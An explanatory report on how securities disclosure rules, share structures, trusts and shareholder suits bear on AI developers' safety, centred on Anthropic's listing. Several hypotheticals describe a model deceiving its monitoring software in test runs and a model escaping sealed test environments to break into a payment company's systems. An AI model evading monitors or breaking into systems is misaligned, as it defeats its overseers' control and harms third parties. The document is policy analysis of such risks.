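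The federal mine regulator already published these records on its website, usually within 24 hours of an inspection, so the law provided a test of whether repeating public information in a financial report makes a difference. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines covered by the law with 23,533 other mines, using data from 2002 to 2013. At the covered mines, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries fell by 13%, relative to the other mines. A later version appeared in an accounting journal as *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017).

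More lenient inspections of companies that had to report serious citations would not explain the fall in injuries. The researchers also found no increase in the less serious citations that companies could leave out, which suggests that inspectors were not downgrading serious ones. The two groups of mines had followed similar trends before the law.

Repeating mine-safety records in financial filings may have worked because the website that already published them was hard to use. It listed each mine separately, often under a subsidiary's name, and the average company in the study owned about 24 mines. The filings put the whole record under the parent company's name, in reports that its executives had to certify. When a company filed an 8-K about an imminent danger, its shares fell by an average of 0.41%. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised socially responsible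 investment.

Christensen and colleagues describe the improvement's cost of about 0.9% as a fall in labour productivity in one place and as extra labour costs relative to revenue in another.

### Does going public make a company less safe?

The mining study shows what happened when companies that already filed with the SEC had to disclose more, but not whether those companies were safer than private ones. Gilje and Wittry (2021) made that comparison in *Is Public Equity Deadly?* by following the same US coal mines as they moved between private and public ownership through IPOs and acquisitions.

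Once a mine was owned by a publicly traded company, safety violations that inspectors considered unlikely to cause an accident rose by 57%. More dangerous violations did not change significantly. Deaths rose by an estimated 0.097 per mine per year, compared with an average of 0.022 across the whole sample. Workers also produced 13.2% more coal per hour, and the increase in violations was concentrated in the mines with the largest productivity gains.

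Gilje and Wittry found these effects only in years when coal prices were falling. They suggest that scattered shareholders can't easily tell whether poor results come from low prices or bad management, so managers cut corners to keep results up. Their paper had not been peer-reviewed, and only 68 of the 1,411 owners it studied were ever public, so a few unusual companies could have affected the findings.

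In a study of other industries, Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017) found that injury and illness rates were roughly a tenth higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The first group appeared to have worked their staff harder and cut discretionary spending, which can include safety training.

Jonathan Cohn and co-authors (2021) studied public companies that private equity firms took private. Injury rates fell by more than a tenth after the buyouts and stayed lower. The companies may have become safer because they no longer had to satisfy the stock market, but their new owners, and often new managers, could also explain the drop.

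These findings are consistent with the mining disclosure study, because going public could make a company take more risks while disclosing its safety record could remove some of them. As a rough illustration, if low-probability violations rose by 57% and disclosure then cut them by 11%, they would still be about 40% above their original level. The illustration is rough because the two percentages measure slightly different things.

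### What companies do with bad news about hacking

Mine inspectors find violations themselves, but outsiders often learn about a cyberattack only if the company tells them. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne (2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with ones they withheld but outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of a disclosed attack and by about 3.6% in the month a withheld attack became public. The researchers concluded that managers tended to withhold the more severe attacks, though investors may also have punished companies for hiding them.

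Disclosure can still help the victims. Sasha Romanosky and co-authors (2011) compared US states before and after they adopted data-breach notification laws and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. The laws gave companies a reason to improve their security, and people who knew their data had been stolen could watch their accounts.

The table compares what the six findings imply for listed AI developers.

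| Finding | For or against public markets? | Main difficulty in applying it to severe AI harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mines became safer when their owners repeated safety records in SEC filings | For | No independent inspector counts AI safety violations in a standard way |
| Mines took more low-probability risks under public ownership | Against | Managers of a coal company are easier to replace than founders who control most of the votes |
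| Injuries were higher at companies that narrowly met profit forecasts | Against | Investors may judge an AI developer more on growth and new models than on quarterly profit |
| Injuries fell after private equity buyouts | Against | A private AI developer may still face strong pressure from investors and competitors |
| Companies withheld the more damaging cyberattacks | Against relying on companies to report on themselves | The difficulty may be greater for AI, because a developer may not know what its own model did |
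| Data-breach laws reduced identity theft | For compulsory notice | Victims of a sudden catastrophe may have no time to protect themselves |

The finding about low-probability risks is probably the most relevant to catastrophic AI harm. A developer can skip a safety test many times without an accident, and each time it gains a few weeks on its competitors. Investors would see the faster release but not the extra risk. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release at Anthropic would survive a missed revenue target. The coal results suggest that a missed target is a good time to check, because the mines became more dangerous when their owners' profits were under pressure.

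Nobody could repeat the mining study for AI catastrophes, because there are too few developers. If ten developers each had a 1% yearly chance of causing a severe incident, they would cause one per decade on average. Reducing that risk by 13% would mean one every eleven and a half years, and detecting the difference would take centuries of data. Researchers could study more frequent events, such as models getting around restrictions, but they would have to assume that fewer small failures mean fewer large ones.

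### How the market received Anthropic's warnings

Investors had read, or at least heard about, Anthropic's warnings of catastrophe, but they still ordered about six times as many shares as were available (The National, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Anthropic priced the shares at $83, above its expected range, and they opened 34% higher, compared with 11% for SpaceX's shares in June (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). By the close, Anthropic's gain had shrunk to 17%, on a day when the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 both fell by more than 2% (Gulf News, *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*).

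A public attack on Anthropic's safety record did not prevent this. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published the "MisAnthropic" statement on 18 November, the day before trading began. The signatories called Anthropic reckless for racing to build self-improving AI while the company itself warned that such AI could escape human control. They also accused it of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests.

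The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that at least 80 people had signed the petition at launch. One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, urged prospective investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones". The total later passed 1,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the economist Oliver Hart and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf signed, and that some signatories want faster AI progress while others want a slowdown.

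The share price doesn't show whether investors ignored the risk. An investor who thought the shares were worth $92 if nothing went badly wrong, but saw a 10% chance of losing everything, would pay about $83. An investor who saw no danger and thought the shares were worth $83 would pay the same.

Estimates of Anthropic's value differed by far more than 10%, so a discount for the risk of catastrophe could easily go unnoticed. The research firm PitchBook valued the company at $1.42 trillion, or $79 a share, while New Constructs, another research firm, had said in October that it might be worth as little as $144 billion.

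The timing makes the effect even harder to measure. Researchers usually study a disclosure by comparing the share price just before and after it, but Anthropic had no listed shares when the press reported its warnings in September. By November, the warnings and most of the criticisms in the statement were no longer new. Investors who had already taken them into account had no reason to change their minds on the first day of trading.

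High demand for an IPO is also weak evidence of what most investors believe. Large investors often order more shares than they want because they expect to receive only part of the order. Banks also tend to price offerings below what the market will pay, and US IPOs have gained almost 19% on average on their first day since 1980, according to the IPO researcher Jay Ritter. Anthropic's 17% gain was therefore about normal. People who thought the company was too dangerous could avoid the shares, but they could not easily bet against them so soon after trading began.

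Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital co-led an Anthropic funding round, said in September that "the market knows how to price risk", according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* He may be right about risks that would mainly hurt Anthropic's business, but investors have much less reason to price in harm to outsiders or human extinction.

The debt market is also inconclusive, because lenders to Anthropic were clearly charging for risk, but nobody can tell whether any of the charge was for an AI disaster. Anthropic's bonds have a BB+ rating, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt seemed to yield about 8.5%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought this was fair compared with other bonds.

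Investors may even reward caution. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day it announced its training delay, though perhaps partly for other reasons. If this happened repeatedly, a listed developer would have less reason to fear that a pause would hurt its share price. But one day isn't enough to establish a pattern, and a two-month delay costs much less than a two-year one.

### What a company may say before an offering

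US law also restricts what a company can say while it prepares to go public. The 1933 Act bans offers to sell shares before the company has filed a registration statement. The SEC counts publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer, even if it never mentions them. If a company violates the ban, which lawyers call "gun-jumping", the SEC can delay the offering, and people who bought shares illegally offered to them can demand their money back for up to a year.

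In 2004 Salesforce had to postpone its IPO after the New York Times profiled its chief executive. The same year, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO, and Google responded by adding the whole interview to its prospectus.

A confidential draft doesn't count as a filing for these purposes, so the strictest period for Anthropic lasted until 26 October, even though it had submitted its draft to the SEC by 1 June.

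| Period | What the rules allow | What Anthropic said about safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Until the public filing on 26 October | No public offers. The company can sound out large investors, publish a short notice of the offering and continue some ordinary communications | A risk report in August and Amodei's essay on 12 September |
| From the filing until the sale on 18 November | Spoken offers. Written offers must be in a prospectus or meet special conditions | The risk factors, and the new text on AI safety added on 2 November |
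| For 25 days after the offering begins | Written sales material if the final prospectus comes with it or before it. Dealers must still supply the prospectus | Amodei's pledge on the day of listing and his essay on 30 November |

In the September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei urged the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes his view that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's models as its staff have. Publishing the essay was sensitive because Anthropic was about to sell shares. It might have made the company seem more frightening to readers, but also more trustworthy than its competitors.

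SEC Rule 163A is probably the most useful exemption for the essay. It protects communications made more than 30 days before the filing if they don't mention the offering. Amodei published the essay 44 days before Anthropic filed, so it met the time limit. But the company must also take reasonable steps to prevent the communication from spreading further during those 30 days, which is difficult if an essay stays on a website. Anthropic could also have argued that an essay about slowing an entire industry was not an offer of shares.

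Press coverage mentions no objection from the SEC, and the offering went ahead. The essay led to speculation, reported by Hindustan Times, that Anthropic would have to amend its draft filing, though John Coffee, a securities-law professor at Columbia, said such amendments were common and quick. In Mowshowitz's reading, the public filing kept Anthropic's promise about outside evaluators but didn't commit the company to slowing down alone.

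Routine safety reports have a safer exemption from the publicity rules than essays do. Rule 169 lets a company that isn't yet listed keep releasing the factual business information it regularly publishes, as long as the information is meant for customers and others rather than investors. A developer that releases test results with every model could probably use this rule. Rule 169 excludes forward-looking information, such as predictions about the future of AI, so the publicity rules interfere more with an executive's warnings about the next model than with data about the current one.

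Securities law doesn't seem to have silenced Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, written at about the time of the public filing, describes Amodei's long public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had criticised the company. Amodei defended Anthropic's record by listing costly decisions it had made for safety, including a delay to one of its Mythos models. A chief executive with more cautious lawyers might have said nothing until the offering was over.

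### Will lawyers thin out safety reports?

The publicity rules stop applying after an offering, but companies can still be liable for misleading investors. Some people worry that this liability will make safety reports less useful. A developer's engineers might want to publish every strange result, but its lawyers would see each one as possible evidence in a lawsuit. Others expect liability to improve the reports, since executives will check a claim more carefully if investors can sue over it.

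Suppose a model deceives its monitoring software in 4 out of 200 test runs. If the developer claims that its monitoring is reliable, or warns only that models "may" evade it, investors could sue, as they did in the *Alphabet* case. It would be safer for the developer to publish the result and explain the test's limits, which is the most useful option for researchers, or to publish nothing, which is often lawful.

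Liability tends to make developers' published claims more accurate, but it also gives developers a reason to publish fewer of them. California's SB 53 limits this second effect by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, though they can still shorten the reports.

Research on ordinary financial disclosure is mixed on whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies disclose more or less. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) found that companies in 827 shareholder class actions gave investors less information after being sued. Thomas Bourveau and co-authors (2018) found that companies issued more forecasts after their states made one type of shareholder lawsuit harder to bring. But Douglas Skinner (1994) found that companies warned investors in advance of about a quarter of their large negative earnings surprises, compared with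 less than a tenth of other earnings news. He argued that fear of lawsuits was one reason.

Research on lawsuits suggests that a developer might become less open after investors sue it, but these studies mostly measure statements about profit. Developers also publish safety results to attract researchers, reassure customers and influence regulators, and they would lose some of those benefits by keeping quiet.

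Fear of liability can also lead a company to say more about danger in its prospectus. Coffee told Hindustan Times that Anthropic's disclosures would limit its liability for securities fraud if disaster struck. The protection comes from warning investors, which a company can do at length without publishing detailed test results in its technical report.

Anthropic's prospectus and risk report also differ, but here the risk report revealed more. Mowshowitz found the prospectus too mild. Yet preparing for an IPO evidently didn't stop Anthropic from publishing a risk report in August, while the SEC was reviewing its draft filing, that included several embarrassing lapses. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists some of them, including training a model directly on misaligned behaviour and leaving unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

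### Safety publications before and after listing

Anthropic has been listed for only a few weeks, so there isn't much to compare. In September it told City AM that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). A court would probably consider this too vague to support a lawsuit.

On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei went further. He said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times. He also acknowledged the conflict with growth in a television interview reported in WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. He compared AI progress to a car that could suddenly go at 200 miles an hour instead of 60, and said Anthropic might choose to drive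 at 90. That is still faster than 60, so the promise is more modest than "slowing down" might suggest.

Eleven days later he announced the training delay. So far, listing hasn't made Anthropic's chief executive noticeably quieter about safety. But speeches and essays reveal little about whether lawyers are removing material from technical reports, because a company can make bold promises while publishing fewer test results.

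Comparing other developers doesn't isolate the effect of being listed either. Google was already listed when it began releasing large language models. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits, and published a short one about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI, which was private, released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and argued that the model was not at the frontier. Both companies were under pressure to release models quickly, so being listed can't fully explain late or missing reports.

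The report that accompanies Anthropic's next major model will be a better test. Researchers could compare it with the reports from before the IPO and check whether it still gives failure rates, describes tests that went badly and comes out on the same day as the model. If Anthropic replaced the failure rates with general warnings, researchers could see the change even though the company might not have broken any disclosure rule.

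## Can shareholders use what they are told?

A shareholder who noticed that Anthropic had replaced its failure rates with general warnings could sell the shares, vote against directors, propose a resolution or sue the directors for neglecting their duties. (A claim that the company misled investors is separate and has its own tests.) How well these options work depends largely on who controls the votes, and founders control them at Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta.

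### Selling, and investors who can't

Selling protects the seller but takes no money from the company, because another investor buys the shares. If enough shareholders sell, raising money becomes more expensive, but Anthropic could probably pay its bills for two years without raising more, so the effect would be slow. Selling also removes the investors who worry most about safety, which leaves management with less demanding owners.

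Pension funds tried to influence Unilever by selling its shares in 2021, after its ice-cream brand Ben & Jerry's said it would stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever had given the brand an independent board that it could not easily overrule. Fortune (2026) reports that several US states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings, and that the company's market value fell by at least $20 billion over the following months. The states' sales were too small to explain most of that fall. Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to a local company the next year, so the wider pressure may have had some effect.

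Index funds don't have this option, because they promise investors that they will hold whatever is in the index. Suppose Anthropic makes up 2% of an index and a fund leaves it out. If Anthropic's shares rise 45% and nothing else moves, the fund falls 0.9 percentage points behind. Large index funds usually try to stay within a few hundredths of a percentage point of the index's return.

Index funds may also have to buy shares soon after a listing. Nasdaq used to require a new company to trade for at least three months before it could join the Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies. Under Nasdaq's 2026 fast-entry rule, a company big enough to rank among the top 40 members can join after 15 trading days. The Tech Portal notes that Anthropic could qualify this way. Its fifteenth trading day is 10 December, before it publishes its first periodic report.

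New York City's pension funds, which manage about $330 billion, had $7 million in Anthropic in October. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*, the city comptroller's office said the funds would "automatically become long-term investors" once Anthropic joined the index they track. If 0.5% of their money were invested in Anthropic, their stake would be worth $1.65 billion.

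The comptroller, Mark Levine, therefore wrote to ask Dario Amodei to pause the listing until Anthropic had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the letter. Anthropic listed five weeks after the letter.

In November, six state financial officers made a more specific request, which included a calculation of how delaying model releases would affect Anthropic's finances. All six had signed *State Officials' Letter to Asset Managers* (Cohen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), addressed to Larry Fink, chief executive of the fund manager BlackRock. The letter called pension funds' holdings in the largest companies "structurally inescapable" and argued that the funds must therefore be free to vote and to press management. Anthropic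 has no legal duty to answer such requests. If it gave a large shareholder material figures in private, Regulation FD would generally require it to publish them.

### Who has the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate ownership from control.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share; together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
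| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, plus Anthropic's charitable fund | None unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, the Founder LLC | One share with 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | One share that elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

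The Class F share also carries the power to fill the three board seats that the trust doesn't control. Public shareholders therefore can't choose any director against the founders' wishes. New shares don't dilute the 50.1%. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still take part in the vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80%.

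Each founder has one vote inside the Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can decide how to use the Class F share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If fewer than four agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, so do 60% of the Class F votes, and it passes.

Even then, the founders could vote their own Class A shares. Financial Express's figures for their holdings, taken from the amended prospectus, add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. That is roughly an eighth of Anthropic's outstanding shares and a larger fraction of its voting shares.

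The founders' control has no fixed end date. It starts to expire only if fewer than three of them remain in the Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day transition then begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

Public shareholders would still not control the board afterwards, because the trust would keep electing most of the directors. Directors would also start serving staggered three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes, so shareholders could replace only about a third of the board in any one year.

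### What the trust can do

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that people with no financial interest in the company would choose most of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original design, in which the trust at first chose one of five directors and gradually gained the power to choose more. In October 2026, the trust's four trustees included the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and a fifth seat was empty.

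The trustees can't order Anthropic to stop a training run. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. They can't dismiss Amodei either. They would have to replace enough of their directors with people willing to halt the run or remove him, which would be slow when the danger is urgent.

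The trust can also lose its board majority through vacancies. In early October one of its four board seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check all the conditions under which someone could change or dissolve the trust.

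The prospectus reveals one limit on the trust. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in thezvi that the founders can overrule it with the employees' support. Employees vote on such matters through Class E, and their votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. He also thinks the trust looks like a good body for general governance but not for AI safety.

The founder share, Class F, was a late addition. Legal 500 reports that the first confidential draft had no such share and let the trust elect a majority of the board. A reader who knew only the earlier plan would have expected a much weaker check on the trust after the founders listed the company.

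Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and may skip some requirements for independent directors. It uses this exemption only to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations and governance. The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both elected by the trust.

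### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors can therefore delay a profitable model for safety reasons without breaching their duty to shareholders.

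The same balancing duty does little to make directors delay one. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. People harmed by a model can't sue to enforce the duty. At a listed company, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, can sue. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million is about 24,100 shares.

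Anthropic recognised this weakness years before it listed. It explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it added the trust because public-benefit status lets directors consider the public but does not make them accountable to it.

### Control at the other listed developers

SpaceX's listing left Elon Musk in control, while Anthropic's divides power among seven founders and a trust. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the company's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta, though he owns only about an eighth of the company. In October, Meta announced a dividend of non-voting shares, which would let him sell or give away stock without losing votes. Legal 500 reports that a shareholder challenged the plan in a Delaware court within a week.

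Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder. Jeff Bezos is Amazon's largest shareholder, with less than a tenth of the votes, and index managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock are among the largest at both companies. A majority of shareholders at either company could therefore elect directors who would slow AI development. But AI safety is only one of many things that affect the value of such large companies, and few investors would replace the board of a profitable company over it.

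### Does founder control make a developer safer?

Founder control lets executives put safety first without worrying that shareholders will remove them. Anthropic warned investors that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. If hedge funds could replace the board, they might campaign to do so after a costly six-month pause. Founder control also makes it much harder for a buyer with no interest in safety to take over the company.

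Investors don't seem to mind weak voting rights much, and past returns help explain why they rarely refuse to buy shares that carry them. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's finding that US technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

The objection is that if the founders are the ones taking the risk, nobody can easily remove them. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the founders' and the trust's interests may differ from those of other shareholders. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, criticised the Ben & Jerry's arrangement on similar grounds. He told Fortune that the brand's independent directors could do what they liked, whatever the damage to Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed".

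Companies can lose money by ignoring outside shareholders, as Meta did. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta had spent years resisting shareholders who raised the issue at its annual meetings. Zuckerberg could defeat their proposals with his own votes, so he didn't need to persuade other shareholders.

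Formal power can also fail when someone uses it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, cites the episode in asking who at Anthropic could really say no. Anthropic's trustees could face the same resistance from staff, some of whom also have formal votes through Class E.

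The case for founder control as a safety measure therefore depends on whether these founders can be trusted. Their decision to delay training in November counts in their favour, but it didn't test whether their control protects the company from shareholders, because the share price rose. Founder control also protects Anthropic only from its shareholders. If the company missed the revenue conditions in its Broadcom loan, the loan's interest rate would go up however the founders voted.

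### Shareholder proposals on AI

Under SEC Rule 14a-8, shareholders can put a proposal in the company's proxy statement if they have held at least $25,000 of its shares for a year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Investors who first bought Anthropic's shares at the offering can't qualify before November 2027. Most proposals are only advisory, so a board can ignore them even if they pass. At Anthropic, the founders can also defeat a proposal.

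When founders control a company, a vote can still show what the other shareholders think, but the overall percentage is misleading. In 2024 Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, asked Meta and Alphabet to report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI. The calculation below assumes that the founders voted against both proposals.

| | Meta | Alphabet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support among all votes | About 17% | About 18% |
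| Votes held by people other than the controlling founders | About 39% | About 49% |
| Support among those votes | About 44% | About 37% |

In December 2024, a proposal asking Microsoft to report on how it obtains data for training AI received about 36% of the vote. Meta's result looks less than half as strong, but its outside shareholders were probably more supportive than Microsoft's. A 2024 proposal for a board committee on AI at Amazon received only about 10%, and founder control doesn't explain that low result. All four proposals concerned ordinary oversight, misinformation or data, so the results don't show how shareholders would vote on slowing development because of catastrophic risk.

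The SEC has since made it easier for companies to leave out shareholder proposals. In February 2025, its staff withdrew guidance that had helped proposals on broad social issues, and went back to asking whether an issue is significant to the particular company. In October, SEC chair Paul Atkins suggested that Delaware law may not entitle shareholders to put purely advisory proposals to a vote. In November, SEC staff stopped giving their view on most requests to exclude proposals for the season ending in September 2026. A company could rely on its own lawyers' judgment, and a shareholder who disagreed might have to sue.

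Large fund managers have also become more cautious about pressing companies in private. In February 2025, SEC staff warned that a holder of more than 5% of a company's shares could lose the right to use a short ownership form if it pushed management too hard, for example by tying its votes for directors to whether the company made a particular change. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended meetings with companies while they studied the guidance.

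### Suing directors who fail to watch for danger

Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. The Delaware case *In re Caremark* (1996) established the duty of oversight, and *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) set the test for a breach. Shareholders must show that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important risks, or that they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. Negligence isn't enough, so these suits usually fail.

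Some shareholder suits get past the first stage when directors neglect a danger central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the board of Blue Bell, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people. According to the shareholder's complaint, the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it.

In 2021 a Delaware judge applied this reasoning to engineering in a case against Boeing's directors. Two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The judge let shareholders proceed with claims that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to add a director with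 safety experience and appoint someone to handle employees' concerns.

A frontier developer's board would struggle to argue that AI safety is not central to its business, especially after giving investors dozens of pages of warnings about it. But Anthropic has a safety committee, so its shareholders would probably need evidence that directors knew of a specific danger and ignored it. Shareholders can ask to inspect board minutes and similar records before suing, although Delaware narrowed this right in 2025.

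The suit would be stronger if the directors had also let the company break the law. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds over the hacking of its software. He found no sufficient link to a violation of law and no sign of bad faith, and he doubted that poor oversight of an ordinary business risk was enough to make directors liable. AI-specific laws could therefore help shareholders. A board that learned its company was ignoring California's duty to report critical safety incidents would be in a much worse position than one that had misjudged a lawful risk.

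Directors can meet this duty and still approve a dangerous model. If they receive honest reports, discuss them properly and decide that the benefits justify the risk, courts will rarely second-guess them. Any damages go to the company for its own losses, which include harm to outsiders only if the company had to pay for it.

The duty also varies by state. Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic are Delaware companies, but Microsoft is incorporated in Washington and SpaceX in Texas. A 2025 Texas law lets a listed company require shareholders to own a minimum stake, which it can set as high as 3% of its shares, before they can sue on its behalf. At SpaceX's offer price, a 3% stake was worth about $53 billion.

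## What do disclosure rules outside the United States require?

The European Union, the UK and Hong Kong legally require listed companies to promptly publish any news likely to move their share price, whatever kind of event it is. US-listed companies instead check whether an event matches an item on Form 8-K, and there is probably no item for a developer's model breaking into another company's systems. Nasdaq has a similar rule on material news, but only the exchange enforces it, whereas companies that break the European or Hong Kong laws can be fined.

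### The European Union and the UK

Article 17 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation applies to companies that have chosen to have their securities traded on an EU market. They must publish "as soon as possible" any inside information that directly concerns them. Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to have a significant effect on the share price if made public. An effect is significant if a reasonable investor would probably use the information in making investment decisions, which is close to the US test for a material fact.

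The two legal tests treat unlikely events differently. Under *Basic*, a small chance of a ruinous event can be material. *Geltl v Daimler* (2012) concerned a chief executive who had discussed resigning weeks before the company announced it. The EU's Court of Justice required a realistic prospect that the future event would happen, and refused to lower this threshold for events that would affect the price more. A 1% yearly chance of catastrophe would therefore probably not count as inside information. A test result that reveals the danger might still count, because the result already exists.

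EU rules let a company delay publishing inside information if it meets three conditions. Before June 2026, the company needed a legitimate interest in waiting, the delay could not mislead the public, and the company had to keep the information confidential, according to Mondaq's *ESMA consults on revised MAR guidelines for delayed disclosure of inside information*. The Listing Act, a 2024 EU law meant to make stock markets more attractive to companies, then replaced the second condition with a requirement that the information not be "in contrast" with the company's latest public statement on the same matter.

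Suppose a developer writes in a blog post that it tests its models in sealed environments, and a month later finds that a model got out. If the news is price-sensitive, the developer can't delay disclosing it, because it contradicts the post. A competitor that has never described its tests might be able to wait. As with half-truths in the United States, what a developer has already said about safety limits its freedom to keep quiet later.

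The Listing Act also changed the rule for decisions and negotiations that happen in stages. Since 5 June 2026, companies have had to disclose only the final event in such a process, unless they can no longer keep the earlier steps confidential, according to Arthur Cox's *EU MAR Reforms* (2026). The European Commission drew up a list of final events, which Ganado's *Publication of EU delegated regulations supplementing the Market Abuse Regulation* describes as non-exhaustive. The EU officially published the list on 16 July, almost six weeks after the new rule took effect.

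This change would matter for a decision to delay training. A safety team might recommend a delay in early November, a committee might support it a week later, and the board might approve it at the end of the month. An EU-listed developer would normally announce only the final decision, but executives who knew about the earlier steps still couldn't trade on them. The company should keep a record of its reasons, because regulators can ask it to justify not disclosing something, as Jones Day's *Inside Information in Protracted Processes* (2026) notes.

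The UK kept Article 17 in its own law when it left the EU, and the Listing Act doesn't apply there. HSF Kramer's *Amendments to EU MAR* confirms that the UK also requires disclosure as soon as possible. But in the UK, the committee's support for a delay could itself be inside information. The developer would then have to announce it or meet the older conditions for waiting, including that waiting doesn't mislead the public.

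### One break-in under six sets of rules

Suppose a developer's model breaks into a payment company's systems during a test on a Monday. The testing team finds out on Wednesday and tells senior executives on Friday. The executives conclude that the news would probably cut the share price by a tenth, because a large customer is likely to leave. An internal inquiry will take three more weeks, and nothing has leaked.

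| Where the developer is listed | When it must announce the break-in | Can it wait for the inquiry to finish? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nasdaq, as a US company | Promptly, under Nasdaq's rule; no 8-K item clearly applies | Yes, if it keeps the news confidential and immediate disclosure would harm its business |
| EU | As soon as possible | Yes, if it has a legitimate interest, keeps the news confidential and has said nothing that contrasts with it |
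| UK | As soon as possible | Yes, on similar conditions, but the delay must not mislead the public |
| Hong Kong | As soon as reasonably practicable | Probably not, though it can take time to establish the basic facts |
| Shanghai | Within two trading days after directors or senior managers learn of it | Probably not, unless an exception for state or commercial secrets applies |
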